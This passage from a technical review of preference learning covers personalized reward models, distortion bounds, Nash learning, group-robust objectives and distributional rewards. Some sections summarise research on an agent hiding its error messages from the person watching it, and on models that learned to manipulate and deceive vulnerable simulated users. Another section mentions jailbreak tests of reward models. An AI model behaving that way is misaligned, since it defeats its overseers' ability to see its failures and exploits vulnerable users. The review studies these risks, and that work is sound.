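Here k⁺ and k⁻ are the model's internal representations of the chosen and rejected responses, v is a learned direction associated with higher reward, and η is the step size. After the update, new responses that resemble the chosen one get a higher reward, and those that resemble the rejected one get a lower reward. Reversing a label reverses the update. In the same test, doing so changed 78% of the correct predictions.

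P-TTT reached 75.4% on a benchmark with the same two simulated user types, compared with 69.6% for its best competitor and 49.9% for a single reward. In these tests, variational preference learning scored 50.2%, far below the roughly 75% that Poddar and colleagues reported. The two studies used different language models, but such a large drop is a reason for caution about rankings of methods tested on simulated users.

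Results from real people are more modest. Zhang, Lin and colleagues built P-GenRM, a model that uses a user's past choices to write a description of the user and a weighted scoring guide for the current question, then scores each response. They compared it with several other methods on PRISM and on Chatbot Arena, where people choose between chatbots' answers. The other methods included SynthesizeMe (2025), which infers a fixed description of each user. All the reward models below have 8 billion parameters.

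| Reward model | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| Single reward | 67.2% | 63.3% |
| Variational preference learning | 58.1% | 58.3% |
| SynthesizeMe with a trained reward model | 69.8% | 62.8% |
| P-GenRM | 72.7% | 65.3% |
| P-GenRM with extra sampling | 75.9% | 68.1% |

The extra sampling averages scores from 16 guides for the user and eight based on similar users. Similar users' preferences alone gave 57.7% on PRISM, worse than the single reward, so each person's own history evidently matters. But some of P-GenRM's lead may come from generating written reasoning before it scores a response, which the single-reward model does not do. The tests also used data selected for being easy to personalize, so the gains may be smaller in ordinary use.

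A better personal reward could still improve the responses people get. In *Rethinking Personalized Generation* (2026), a language model wrote 64 candidates for each request, and an ideal selector picked the one closest to a reference text for that user. The best general reward model achieved between −5% and 23% of the ideal selector's improvement over a single response. The language model could already write suitable text, but the reward model often failed to pick it.

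Describing the user to an AI judge may not be enough. In *Test-Time Personalization* (2026), a small model given such a description picked the better of two texts 49.9% of the time, no better than chance. A reward model trained for each user improved the selected text's score by 15.5%. Both papers measured quality by word overlap with a reference text, which is only a rough guide to what a person would prefer.

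### When the rater sees too little

Sometimes the policy has information that the rater lacks. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes an AI agent that installs software while a person watches its output. The agent can redirect error messages so the person never sees them. If no message appears, the person can't tell whether the agent left the system alone or tried to install the software, failed and hid the error.

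Suppose the person values an untouched system at 0 and a failed installation at −1, and thinks the two are equally likely when no message appears. A failure with a visible error then seems worth −1, and a hidden failure seems worth −0.5. By the Bradley-Terry formula, the person prefers the hidden failure about 62% of the time, although both are really worth −1.

Lang and colleagues show that standard training learns how good events look to the rater, which can differ from how good they are by the rater's own reward. For a given policy, let J be the average true reward and J_obs the average reward as it appears to the rater. Let E⁺ be the average amount by which the rater overestimates the reward, and E⁻ the average amount by which the rater underestimates it. Then

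J_obs = J + E⁺ − E⁻.

If a change of policy lowers J without lowering J_obs, E⁺ must rise or E⁻ must fall. Lang and colleagues call the first case deceptive inflation, which happens, for example, when an agent hides its errors. They call the second overjustification, in which the policy sacrifices something the rater values to make its good work more visible. For example, an agent might print detailed logs that the user would rather not read. Lang and colleagues prove that, when the same events always produce the same observations, a policy that is optimal for the learned reward but not for the true one must show at least one of these behaviours.

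The proxy is then hackable even under the reward of the person who supplied the comparisons. Recording who the rater is doesn't solve this problem. Agreement between raters doesn't rule it out either, because everyone who sees the same incomplete output may make the same mistake.

Developers could show raters the full logs, if the raters can understand them. They could also model what raters believed when they made each choice. Lang and colleagues show that modeling these beliefs sometimes recovers the true reward. In other cases, several rewards fit all the comparisons equally well, and optimizing the wrong one can lead to arbitrarily large losses.

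### The limits of personalization

Even a good method can't use context that nobody recorded. A new user has no history, and a student may not want to tell a chatbot how much their family earns. Past choices can also mislead when circumstances change, as they would for the driver who has now arrived home.

*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (Gârbacea, 2026) argues that personalization can serve people with minority preferences better without making the model worse for the majority. This is plausible for tone or level of detail, because one user's formal answer doesn't prevent another from getting a casual one. The claim fails when a response affects other people. A committee that asks for a public statement needs one text, even if its members' tastes differ, and a recipe for a poison can harm people outside the conversation.

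Gârbacea therefore proposes that models adapt to each user only within safety limits that apply to everyone. But people also disagree about those limits, and personalization can't settle that disagreement because the limits have to be the same for everyone.

A model may also learn to win a user's approval without serving the user's interests. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) trained language models on feedback from simulated users, which stood in for signals such as a thumbs-up. The models reliably learned extreme forms of manipulation and deception. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the models learned to identify and target them while behaving appropriately with everyone else.

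This doesn't require a separate reward for each user, because the conversation can reveal who is vulnerable. Suppose 2% of users are vulnerable, and manipulation raises their approval rate from 50% to 90% but lowers everyone else's from 50% to 10%. Manipulating everyone would reduce overall approval by 38 percentage points, while manipulating only the vulnerable users would increase it by 0.8 points, so optimization favours the targeted policy. That policy would be hard to detect, since a random sample of 50 users would include no vulnerable ones about 36% of the time.

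The experiment used simulated users, so it is evidence of what this kind of training can produce, but not of how often commercial chatbots manipulate people. A personalized reward could make the problem worse if it is learned mainly from one person's approval, because other people's judgments would do little to correct it. Independent reviewers could provide a check, but they may not know the user's circumstances, which were the reason for personalizing the reward.

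## Whether optimizing the aggregate leaves raters worse off

Personalization has limits, and some responses must be the same for everyone, so developers still have reason to optimize aggregate rewards. Most of the theory measures how far the resulting policy falls short of the best achievable average utility. Few experiments check whether that policy leaves anyone worse off than the reference policy would.

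### Distortion

Gölz and colleagues adapt a measure from voting theory called distortion. It is the worst-case ratio between the best achievable average utility and the average utility that a training method achieves. They assume that every rater has a utility between 0 and 1 for each response and chooses between responses x and y by a personal Bradley-Terry formula:

P(the rater prefers x to y) = σ(β(u(x) − u(y))), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^−t).

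β, which they call the temperature, is the same for every rater and sets how reliably raters choose the option with higher utility. If x is worth 1 to a rater and y is worth 0, the rater picks x 73% of the time at β = 1 and 99.3% of the time at β = 5. At β = 10, the rater picks y only about once in 22,000 choices.

A distortion of 2 means that, for the worst-case population, the method achieves half the average utility that a developer who knew everyone's utilities could achieve. The definition assumes unlimited comparisons, so it doesn't count losses from having too little data. If training keeps the policy within a certain distance of the reference policy, the ideal policy used for comparison must stay within the same distance.

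The ratio depends on what counts as zero. Average utilities of 0.20 and 0.08 give a ratio of 2.5, but if every response were worth 1 more to everybody, the ratio would be 1.1. Distortion is therefore easiest to interpret when a utility of 0 means the response is worthless to the rater.

### A loss that no method can rule out

Gölz and colleagues prove that if each rater supplies one comparison and there are many possible responses, no method can guarantee a distortion below

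(β/2) × (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β).

This is about 2.5 at β = 5 and 5.0 at β = 10.

The proof uses a population with a small, intense minority and a mild majority. The minority values one special response, a, at 1 and all others at 0. The majority values a at 0 and all others at a small amount, ε. The two groups' sizes are such that their votes on a exactly cancel. At β = 5 and ε = 0.1, the minority is 19.9% of the population. Its members choose a over another response 99.3% of the time, and members of the majority do so 37.8% of the time, so a's overall win rate is

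0.199 × 0.993 + 0.801 × 0.378 = 0.50.

The other responses also tie with each other, because nobody values one of them more than another. Every comparison is therefore 50-50, and even unlimited data can't show which response is best. A method that has to guess among hundreds of responses will almost never pick a, even though a has an average utility of 0.199 and the others have 0.080. The ratio is 2.48, and it approaches the bound as ε shrinks.

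The loss arises because the logistic curve flattens as the difference in utility grows. A small difference moves a rater's choices well away from 50–50, but one ten times as large moves them much less than ten times as far. The bound is the curve's slope at zero, ¼, divided by its average slope between zero and the largest possible difference, (σ(β) − ½)/β.

If raters supply several comparisons each, a method could in principle find *a* from patterns within each person's choices. The bound still applies to any method, including standard reward learning, that gives little probability to a response that loses to every other.

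### How much standard reward learning can lose

Without a limit on distance from the reference policy, strong optimization always produces the response with the highest learned reward, which is the Borda winner. Gölz and colleagues show that the worst-case distortion is then at least roughly β when β is large, and at most the square of the unavoidable bound, or about β²/4. At β = 5, their formulas give a range of 3.5 to 6.4. This is much better than in classical voting theory, where voters always choose the option they prefer and Borda count has infinite distortion.

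A limit on distance can make the worst case much worse, even though it is meant to make training safer. The example that shows this has three kinds of response, with the following utilities at β = 5.

| Response | Utility to the minority (6.3%) | Utility to the majority (93.7%) | Average utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | 0.2 | 0.19 |
| b | 1 | 0 | 0.06 |
| c | 0 | 1 | 0.94 |

In general, the majority values a at 1/β, and the minority's share is 10/(10 + e^β), which shrinks roughly in proportion to e^−β.

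Suppose first that the comparison data contain many near-copies of c, so that a and b mostly appear against c and usually lose. Response b wins 6.9% of these comparisons because the minority strongly prefers it to c. Response a wins only 4.8% because the minority is indifferent between a and c, and the majority chooses a over c 1.8% of the time. The learned reward therefore ranks b above a. Response a beats b in 69% of direct comparisons, but these are too rare to change the ranking. At β = 5, about 19 equally common copies of c are enough to produce this error.

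Suppose also that the reference policy produces a and b about equally often and c almost never. Moving all the probability from a to b gives a KL divergence of ln 2, or about 0.69, from the reference policy. Giving c a 10% share would give a divergence of about 1.75 if the reference policy produced c once in a billion answers, and more if c were rarer. A limit of about 0.69 therefore allows any split between a and b but very little c. Optimization moves the policy to b because b has a higher learned reward than a.

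Average utility falls from 0.125 under the reference policy to 0.063 after training. Always giving *a* would have raised it to 0.187, so the distortion is about 3.0. The majority's utility drops from 0.1 to 0, leaving 94% of raters worse off than before training.

As β grows, a's average utility shrinks like 1/β and b's shrinks like e^−β, so their ratio grows exponentially. At β = 10, the ratio is about 220.

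### How likely the exponential case is

*Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (Oko, Ulichney and colleagues) shows that the exponential loss in the example comes from a large mismatch between the comparison data and the reference policy. The paper studies standard reward learning with clipping, which truncates extreme learned rewards before the policy is optimized. In a representative case, distortion is of order β × B, up to logarithmic factors, where B is an upper bound on the logarithm of the ratio between how often a response appears in the data and how often the reference policy produces it.

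If the data come from the reference policy itself, distortion is only of order β, which is the best possible up to a constant factor. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* describes the loss as relatively moderate unless the mismatch is extreme. It shares an author, Nika Haghtalab, with the earlier paper that gave the exponential bound, so its result refines the earlier one more than it disputes it.

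The mismatch in the three-response example is extreme. At β = 10, c must appear roughly 3,100 times as often as a or b in the data, while the reference policy almost never produces it. Ouyang and colleagues had contractors rank responses from the model they were training, which should keep the mismatch much smaller. A developer who reuses comparisons of another model's responses can be less sure that the mismatch is small.

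Gölz and colleagues also prove that standard reward learning can have unlimited distortion at any β if the two responses in a pair are not drawn independently. They raise the same concern about Chatbot Arena, which fits a Bradley-Terry model for its leaderboard and shows people new and highly ranked models more often.

### Why Nash learning attains the bound

Nash learning from human feedback, which Munos and colleagues introduced in 2024, estimates how often each response beats each other response instead of reducing the comparisons to one reward per response. It then treats the choice of a policy as a game in which two players each pick a policy within the permitted distance of the reference policy. A player's payoff is the chance that a random rater prefers that player's response, minus the chance that the rater prefers the opponent's. The developer uses an equilibrium policy of this game,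 which has the highest worst-case payoff against permitted opponents.

Both players have the same options, so an equilibrium policy wins at least half the time on average against any opponent, including π*, the permitted policy with the highest average utility.

Gölz and colleagues turn this win rate into a statement about utility. Let L = ¼ be the slope of the logistic curve at zero, and let ℓ = (σ(β) − ½)/β be its average slope out to the largest gap. For every rater and every pair of responses,

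P(x preferred to y) − ½ ≤ β(L × u(x) − ℓ × u(y)).

Now let x come from the Nash policy and y from π*, and average over raters and responses. The left side is at least zero, because the Nash policy wins at least half the time. Writing U for average utility, we get

L × U(Nash) ≥ ℓ × U(π*), and so U(π*) / U(Nash) ≤ L/ℓ.

The ratio L/ℓ equals the lower bound that no method can beat. The proof works for any reference policy, permitted distance and way of sampling pairs, provided the win rates are known. In the three-response example, Nash learning chooses a over b because a wins their direct comparisons, however rare those are in the data.

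The table compares the results at two values of β.

| Method | Distortion at β = 5 | Distortion at β = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible guarantee, attained by Nash learning | 2.5 | 5.0 |
| Standard reward learning, no limit on distance | 3.5 to 6.4 | 8.0 to 25 |
| Standard reward learning with a limit, in the three-response example | 3.0 | 220 |

Rare comparisons are still a practical problem for Nash learning. The error in the estimated win rate between two responses depends on how often that pair appears in the data, and a language model can produce far more pairs than anyone can label.

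### An average can hide individual losses

Some raters can lose even when the distortion is 1. In the coin-flip population, always giving response a has the highest average utility, but 80% of raters would get nothing and would prefer any other response. Nash learning can also leave raters worse off. In the earlier medical example, it would always give the direct answer that three of five raters prefer, and the other two would fall from 0.50 under the reference policy to 0.

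A distortion bound doesn't even guarantee that training improves the average. At β = 5, the best possible bound guarantees only 39% of the highest achievable average utility. If the reference policy already achieves 60% of that maximum, training could lower average utility by a third and still satisfy the bound.

### Objectives that protect the worst-off group

MaxMin-RLHF, a method from 2024, replaces the average with the result for the worst-off group. Its developers, Chakraborty and colleagues, argued that standard training may follow the majority and ignore a minority. As Gölz and colleagues describe this line of work, the developer groups raters by their preferences, learns a separate reward for each group, and looks for the policy that maximizes

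the smallest of J₁(π), J₂(π), …, J_K(π),

where J_k(π) is the expected reward of policy π for group k.

This can produce a compromise that is better for every rater than the reference policy. In the medical example, the compromise would give the direct answer 37.5% of the time and the answer with warnings the rest of the time. Every rater would then get 0.625, compared with 0.47 or 0.50 under the reference policy.

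But, as with Ann and Ben earlier, a worst-off rule depends on the zero point the developer chooses for each group's scale. In the college example, if zero means never mentioning the Pell Grant, high-income users are the worst-off group whenever the chatbot mentions it, so the max-min policy never does. The low-income students would then lose any benefit they had under the reference policy.

If zero is instead each group's reward under the reference policy, any change in how often the grant is mentioned would push one group below zero, so the max-min policy keeps the frequency the same. This version protects every group from loss, at least when the group's estimated reward is accurate. It also blocks extra mentions of the grant, although each one helps a low-income student ten times as much as it hurts a high-income one.

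Group Robust Preference Optimization, also from 2024, applies the worst-group idea to training error. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, give its objective as

minimize, over policies π, the largest of L₁(π), …, L_K(π),

where L_k(π) is the average loss from direct preference optimization on group k's comparisons. The method tells the policy which group a user belongs to and gives more weight during training to groups with larger losses.

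Brodkey and colleagues point out that a group's loss can be far above the lowest it could have had, even when it is not the largest of any group. Suppose one group's members split evenly on every pair, so no policy can bring its loss below 0.69. Members of a second group agree 95% of the time, so its loss could be as low as 0.20. A policy that leaves the second group at 0.60 scores just as well on this objective as one that reaches 0.20.

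Groupwise Learning from Human Feedback (GLHF) compares each group's results with those of the best fixed mixture of responses for that group. It maintains one policy per group and handles overlapping groups by blending the policies of all the groups a user belongs to. With enough data, every group's distortion is at most the bound for Nash learning. A group's distortion approaches 1 if its members share a favourite response that the policy is allowed to choose every time.

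Even with the guarantee, a group can end up worse off than under the reference policy when preferences within the group vary. Setting a minimum utility for each group would address this directly. Brodkey and colleagues describe a 2026 method by Latham and Moharrami that maximizes average utility subject to such minimums for protected groups. If each minimum were set at the group's utility under the reference policy, no group as a whole would lose, though individual members still could.

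### Experiments on groups

The closest direct evidence of groups doing worse than under a reference policy comes from Brodkey and colleagues, who used data from the Great American Coffee Taste Test, in which people rated four coffees from 1 to 5. They converted the ratings to utilities between 0 and 1 and simulated one comparison for each person in the training data, with the higher-rated coffee winning and ties decided at random. The reference policy served each coffee with equal probability. They then evaluated the trained policies on the ratings of people outside the training data.

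The analysis covered 3,369 people, both as a whole and in five overlapping subgroups. Two methods, Nash learning and GLHF with everyone in a single group, learned one mixture of coffees for the whole population. Compared with the unoptimized reference policy, both raised average utility overall but lowered it for several subgroups.

The distortion of the worst-off group in each run averaged 1.12 under the reference policy (an equal mixture), 1.28 under Nash learning and 1.25 under single-group GLHF. It averaged 1.08 when GLHF could use people's group memberships. The worst-off group therefore got roughly 89% of its best achievable utility from the reference policy and 78% from Nash learning.

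Allowing Nash learning to move further from the reference policy brought the population closer to its best fixed mixture, but made results worse for women, people aged 45 or over, and people who rated their coffee expertise at 4 or below. This matches the theory, since a single policy moves towards the population's preferences and away from those of these groups.

The ratings came from real people, but the experiment involved no language model and didn't test standard reward learning. The researchers chose three of the five subgroups partly because those groups' preferences conflicted with the population's, and they had explored the data beforehand. The study therefore shows that such losses can occur with real people's preferences, but not how common they are. Some members of a subgroup may also have gained or lost in ways its average doesn't show.

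In a second experiment in the same paper, by contrast, the worst-served group gained from a shared policy, but less than it could have. Claude Haiku 4.5 rated six answers to "Why is the sky blue?", two of them false, while playing 16 personas that differed in age, education, technical background and taste in writing. Worst-group distortion fell from 1.74 under the reference policy to 1.36 with Nash learning and 1.07 with GLHF using the persona groups. These true rewards were simulated, and a model playing a persona may rate answers differently from the people it imitates.

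The reference policy in the medical experiment gave a third of its probability to the two false answers, which were rarely anyone's favourite. Training could help all the groups by making those answers less likely. The coffee experiment had no comparable error to remove, so a gain for one group more easily meant a loss for another. A language model that has only had imitation training probably still makes many mistakes that nobody likes. Early optimization may therefore help nearly everyone, as in the medical experiment, with losses appearing only later.

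### What is known about language models

Other studies of disagreement often count the options that people lose but don't measure harm. In the Malaysian study by Chua and colleagues, choosing the most accepted response to each prompt would discard 54% of the acceptances that participants gave. But a participant who accepts two responses may lose little by getting only one. The most accepted response was acceptable to the participant in 286 of 321 cases (89%).

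Random acceptance would again have produced almost the same figure, about 86%. The study also didn't train a model, so it can't show whether optimization makes anyone worse off.

Chua and colleagues cite *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values* (Ali et al., 2026) as showing that the demographic mix of raters, how disagreement is handled, the rating scale and the optimization method can all change how a model behaves. This makes unequal effects across groups plausible, but a group is worse off only if its members value the new responses less than the old ones.

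In support of personalization, Gârbacea cites results on the LaMP benchmark, where personalized models outperformed others by 15% to 30%. This kind of gap measures what users could gain from personalization, and it would exist even if ordinary training had already left every user better off than the reference policy did.

There is little direct evidence that optimizing an aggregate reward for a language model leaves a group of real people worse off than under the reference policy. The coffee study finds such losses using human tastes, but it doesn't involve a language model. Williams and Carroll's manipulation experiment used simulated vulnerable users, and the training signal was each user's own feedback rather than an aggregate.

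Developers could test for losses directly, since they usually still have the reference policy. They could show each rater unlabelled responses from the reference and trained policies and count the raters who usually prefer the reference. Some raters would appear worse off by chance. A rater who prefers the trained policy 60% of the time would still favour the reference in at least 11 of 20 comparisons about 13% of the time.

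Developers could therefore give 20 new comparisons to each rater who appears worse off. If all these raters were false alarms of this kind, only about one in eight would favour the reference policy again, whereas raters who really prefer it usually would. Developers should also ask raters how much better the preferred response is, because a rater can prefer the trained policy most of the time and still be worse off overall if its few worse answers matter much more.

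## How distributional preference models represent disagreement, and what they achieve

Asking every rater to compare the reference and trained policies is a slow way to find responses that divide people. A reward model could flag them earlier, but only if it gives each response more than a single number. With a single number, a response that everyone values at 0.5 can get the same reward as one that half the raters value at 1 and half at 0.

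Siththaranjan and colleagues introduced distributional preference learning in 2023. It predicts a distribution of possible utilities for each response instead of a single number. For response a, this distribution should match the values that u(a, z) takes as the hidden context z varies, for example from one rater or labelling instruction to the next. The method needs only ordinary comparisons, with no record of who made them.

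### Two versions and their losses

The mean-and-variance version gives each response two numbers, a mean μ(a) and a standard deviation σ(a), and treats the utility as normally distributed. To predict a choice, imagine drawing one utility for a and another, independently, for b. The predicted chance that a rater prefers a is the chance that its utility is the higher of the two:

P(a preferred to b) = Φ((μ(a) − μ(b)) / √(σ(a)² + σ(b)²)).

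Here Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, so Φ(0) is 0.5 and Φ(1) is about 0.84. As in Bradley-Terry fitting, the loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the rater's choice.

Suppose the means are 2 for a and 1 for b, and the standard deviations are 0.6 and 0.8. The square root is √(0.36 + 0.64) = 1, so the model predicts that raters choose a with probability Φ(1) = 0.841. The loss is −ln 0.841 = 0.17 if the rater chooses a and −ln 0.159 = 1.84 if the rater chooses b. If a's standard deviation rises to 1.83, the square root doubles to 2, the predicted probability of choosing a falls to Φ(0.5) = 0.691, and the two losses become 0.37 and 1.18. A wider spread therefore raises the loss a little when the rater chooses the option with the higher mean, and lowers it by more when the rater chooses the other option.

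The categorical version drops the bell curve. It fixes n evenly spaced utilities, u₁ to uₙ, and predicts the probability pᵢ(a) that response a has each one. The chance that a rater prefers a to b is then

the sum over all i and j of pᵢ(a) × pⱼ(b) × (1 if uᵢ > uⱼ, ½ if they are equal, 0 otherwise),

and the loss is again minus its logarithm. Suppose there are three possible utilities, 0, 0.5 and 1. The model puts 20% of a's probability on 1 and 80% on 0, and all of b's on 0.5. It then predicts that a wins 20% of the time, and the loss is 1.61 if a rater chooses a and 0.22 if the rater chooses b. Response a could be the information about the Pell Grant, which a few students badly want and most don't. A normal distribution has only one peak, so it can't represent two such camps.

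### Why the spread does not vanish with more data

If 75% of raters choose a over b, whether there are 100 raters or a million, the average loss of the mean-and-variance version is lowest when the formula gives 0.75. This happens when the gap between the means is 0.67 times the square root. If both standard deviations were zero, the model would predict that every rater chooses the response with the higher mean, and one dissenting vote would make the loss infinite.

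Win rates against other responses can show which of two responses is more divisive, but comparisons between the two alone can't. Suppose a and b each win half of their comparisons with each other, b beats a third response, c, 95% of the time, and a beats c only 70% of the time. A Bradley-Terry model can't reproduce these rates, because the even split between a and b requires equal rewards, which imply equal chances against c. The mean-and-variance version can, by giving a the same mean as b but a wider spread. If b and c have the same standard deviation, a's must be about 4.3 times as large. Even so, comparisons leave some features of the distributions undetermined.

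Siththaranjan and colleagues summarise the effect of hidden context on a whole dataset with a measure borrowed from regression:

r² = variance of μ(a) / (variance of μ(a) + average of σ(a)²),

where both terms are taken over responses drawn uniformly at random. If r² is 1, the prompt and response explain all the variation in utility. The remainder, 1 − r², is the share due to hidden context.

In the earlier example, where context matters only for responses numbered 0.8 or higher, the average utilities have a variance of 0.083 and context adds an average variance of 0.163, so the true r² is 0.34. The distributional models correctly predicted wide distributions for those responses.

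A low r² indicates that something is missing from the model's inputs. It doesn't necessarily mean that raters have conflicting interests, because careless clicks and firm dissent both widen the predicted distribution. Siththaranjan and colleagues recommend reading the responses with the widest distributions to find out what is missing.

### The experiment with hidden objectives

Their main test used HH-RLHF, the Anthropic dataset that pools helpfulness and harmlessness labels. The models aren't told which objective a rater was following, but in the original data the prompt usually revealed it, because most helpfulness prompts were ordinary requests and most harmlessness prompts were attempts to provoke bad behaviour. The researchers therefore had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data using the opposite objective. When GPT-3.5 used the same objective as the original rater, its labels matched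 that rater's 63% of the time.

They then trained 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 models as reward models. For the mean-and-variance version, r² was 0.89 on the helpfulness labels, 0.77 on the harmlessness labels and 0.53 on the two combined. For the categorical version, it was 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. In both versions, the lower r² on the combined data indicated that information was missing. But r² is only useful for comparing datasets under the same version, because 0.53 is the value for the combined data in one version and for the harmlessness data alone in the other. The categorical version's training also included a small bonus for spreading out the probabilities, which may be one reason its values are lower.

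Siththaranjan and colleagues then tested whether the predicted spread could protect a chatbot from jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick it into a harmful answer. They took 187 such prompts, each with one safe and one harmful response, and counted how often each reward model scored the harmful response higher. For the distributional models, they also compared the responses by the 0.01 quantile of predicted utility, the value that the utility has only a 1% chance of falling below. For a normal distribution, this is μ − 2.33σ.

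| Reward model | Labels | Harmful response preferred | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean-and-variance, scored by mean | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean-and-variance, 0.01 quantile | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical, scored by mean | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical, 0.01 quantile | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

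One prompt asked for a Wikipedia article on the tools needed to cut down a stop sign. The distributional model gave the harmful article a higher mean than the refusal, but also a wider spread, because the article is both helpful and harmful. With invented numbers, if the article has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, and the refusal has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.3, their 0.01 quantiles are −1.33 and −0.20. The refusal therefore ranks higher when responses are compared by that quantile.

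The improvement comes entirely from the cautious scoring. Both distributional models preferred the harmful response more often than the standard model did when responses were scored by their means. With cautious scoring, the best result was a preference for the harmful response on 13.4% of prompts, against 25.1% for the standard model, a difference of 22 prompts out of 187. The difference for the mean-and-variance version was nine prompts.

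The experiment also made the hidden objective harder to infer than it was in the original data. Siththaranjan and colleagues acknowledge that a developer who knows the objective can train a separate model for each one. They see the method as valuable when nobody recorded the context, such as when raters read the same instructions differently. They didn't train a chatbot on any of these rewards.

### Spotting the pairs that divide people

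Zhang and colleagues studied diverging preferences in MultiPref and HelpSteer2. To test whether distributional models can find real disagreement between people, they trained several on those datasets, making two changes to the 2023 method.

Their first change concerns independence. The original formula draws the two utilities separately, although the same person judges both responses. Suppose raters are split over a long answer, and a second answer is the same text with a typo corrected. Everyone prefers the corrected one. But independent draws from two wide and nearly identical distributions predict an almost even vote. Zhang and colleagues therefore replaced the variance of the difference with

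σ(a)² + σ(b)² − 2ρσ(a)σ(b),

where ρ is a correlation that they set during training from the share of raters who called the pair a tie.

They also used the strength of each preference. In their model, a difference in utility below 0.5 in either direction is a tie, a difference from 0.5 to 1.5 is a slight preference, and anything larger is a significant one. If the difference has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, the model predicts that 31% of raters significantly prefer a, 38% slightly prefer it, 24% see a tie and 7% prefer b. With a standard deviation of 3, 43% significantly prefer a and 20% significantly prefer b. Training minimizes the KL divergence between these predictions and the raters' labels. For HelpSteer2, they also trained a classifier that predicts the share of raters giving each score from 1 to 5.

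The table shows how often each model picked the response that raters preferred, and its AUROC for detecting diverging pairs. AUROC is the chance that a random diverging pair gets a higher disagreement score than a random agreed pair, so guessing would give 0.5.

| Model | MultiPref accuracy | MultiPref AUROC | HelpSteer2 accuracy | HelpSteer2 AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, majority labels | 66.3% | 0.458 | 68.3% | 0.482 |
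| 2023 mean-and-variance loss | 53.3% | 0.549 | 57.4% | 0.573 |
| Revised mean-and-variance model | 66.4% | 0.615 | 68.4% | 0.582 |
| Five-way classifier | – | – | 65.9% | 0.648 |

The best distributional model on each dataset improved AUROC by roughly 0.16 over the Bradley-Terry model, with little or no drop in accuracy. The 2023 loss did much worse, and on MultiPref it was barely better than chance at picking the preferred response. Siththaranjan and colleagues did not see such poor results on their own data, so the problem may be how that loss handles these datasets, where it ignores ties and preference strength.

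With an AUROC of 0.65, the classifier is still weak at detecting disagreement on a single pair, but it can help people decide which prompts to read. Zhang and colleagues used it to rank the prompts in WildBench, a benchmark in which an AI judge scores chatbots' answers, and read the 50 it ranked most divisive. In 21 of them, the disagreement was over whether to comply or refuse, and the AI judge favoured the complying response every time. Eight were underspecified. In six of those, a model asked the user to clarify, and it lost in five. Zhang and colleagues propose removing such prompts from general benchmarks, since the judge rewards one side of a question people disagree on.

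### Distributions of any shape

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) extends the categorical idea by having a language model predict the probability of each score on a rating scale. The method can also use labels that mark a response as good, normal or bad. The paper reports accuracy 2.9% to 7.4% higher than earlier reward models.

Wang and colleagues built their diffusion reward model to avoid choosing the distribution's shape or a set of scores in advance. Like many image generators, the model starts from random noise and removes it step by step, but it produces a reward instead of a picture. A frozen language model first turns the prompt and response into a list of numbers, which a small network uses to guide the removal of noise. Each run gives one possible reward, and 32 runs give a rough distribution, which may have several peaks.

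Their main version learned from 569,000 examples with ratings for up to 19 attributes, such as helpfulness and coherence. They compared its distributions with the individual ratings in HelpSteer2. One measure was the Wasserstein distance, the average distance probability must move along the rating scale to turn one distribution into the other. For helpfulness, it was 0.80, compared with 1.03 for a baseline that predicts the dataset's overall distribution for every response. For correctness, the diffusion model did better than the baseline on this measure (0.85 against 1.02) but slightly worse on two others.

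The model also produced separated clusters more often when raters disagreed more: for 38% of responses whose helpfulness ratings differed by at most one point, 56% of those whose ratings differed by at least two, and 63% of those with both low and high ratings. This is the right trend, but 38% is a high rate of separated clusters for responses on which raters nearly agreed. The comparison also omits the obvious baseline, a normal or categorical distribution fitted to each response. On standard benchmarks, the diffusion model averaged 66.2%, compared with 66.1% for an earlier model that predicts a mean and variance.

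The distributions helped identify which of the model's decisions were doubtful. On one set of helpfulness comparisons, accuracy rose from 80.8% to 88.1% when Wang and colleagues dropped the 30% of pairs about which the model was least certain. With a single-reward model, one can also drop the pairs whose two scores are closest, so some of this gain may not require a distribution.

The model also served as the reward for training a chatbot. The chatbot's score on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, rose from 59.4 to 74.8 with this training, compared with 73.6 when the reward came from the best single-reward model tested. These scores measure general quality and don't measure whether fewer raters were worse off.

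### Cautious choice among responses

A developer can also use the distribution when a chatbot answers, without retraining it. Zou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DARC*, generate several candidate responses to a prompt and pick one by its entropic value,

V(a) = −(1/β) × ln(the average over raters of e^(−βR)),

where R is a rater's satisfaction with the response and β sets the degree of caution. As β approaches zero, V approaches the average rating. As β grows, V approaches the lowest rating. The rule therefore fills the gap between maximizing the average and protecting the worst-off rater.

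Suppose everyone gives response A a rating of 7, while 80% of people give response B a 9 and the rest give it a 1. B has the higher average, 7.4. At β = 0.01 its entropic value is 7.35, still above A's 7. B's value falls to 6.81 at β = 0.1 and 2.61 at β = 1, so the rule picks A in both cases. Zou and colleagues show that the entropic value is also the lowest total an adversary could reach by changing the mix of raters, where the total is the average rating plus a penalty of 1/β times the KL divergence from the real mix.

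They tested this on MT-Bench prompts with human ratings, using different raters for selection and evaluation. Picking the candidate with the highest estimated average gave a mean rating of 7.56, and the entropic rule gave 7.84. A variant that picks the least divisive candidate among those with nearly the highest value gave 8.08 and reduced the standard deviation between raters from 0.67 to 0.55. On the 20% of prompts with the most disagreement, this variant raised the mean rating from 7.62 to 8.34.

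Caution also raised the average among new raters. No rule can beat picking the response with the highest estimated average when judged on those same estimates, so the gain with new raters suggests that the winning estimates were often too high. Divisive responses have less reliable averages when few people rate them. Part of the benefit therefore came from estimating the average better, and would help even a developer who cared only about the average.

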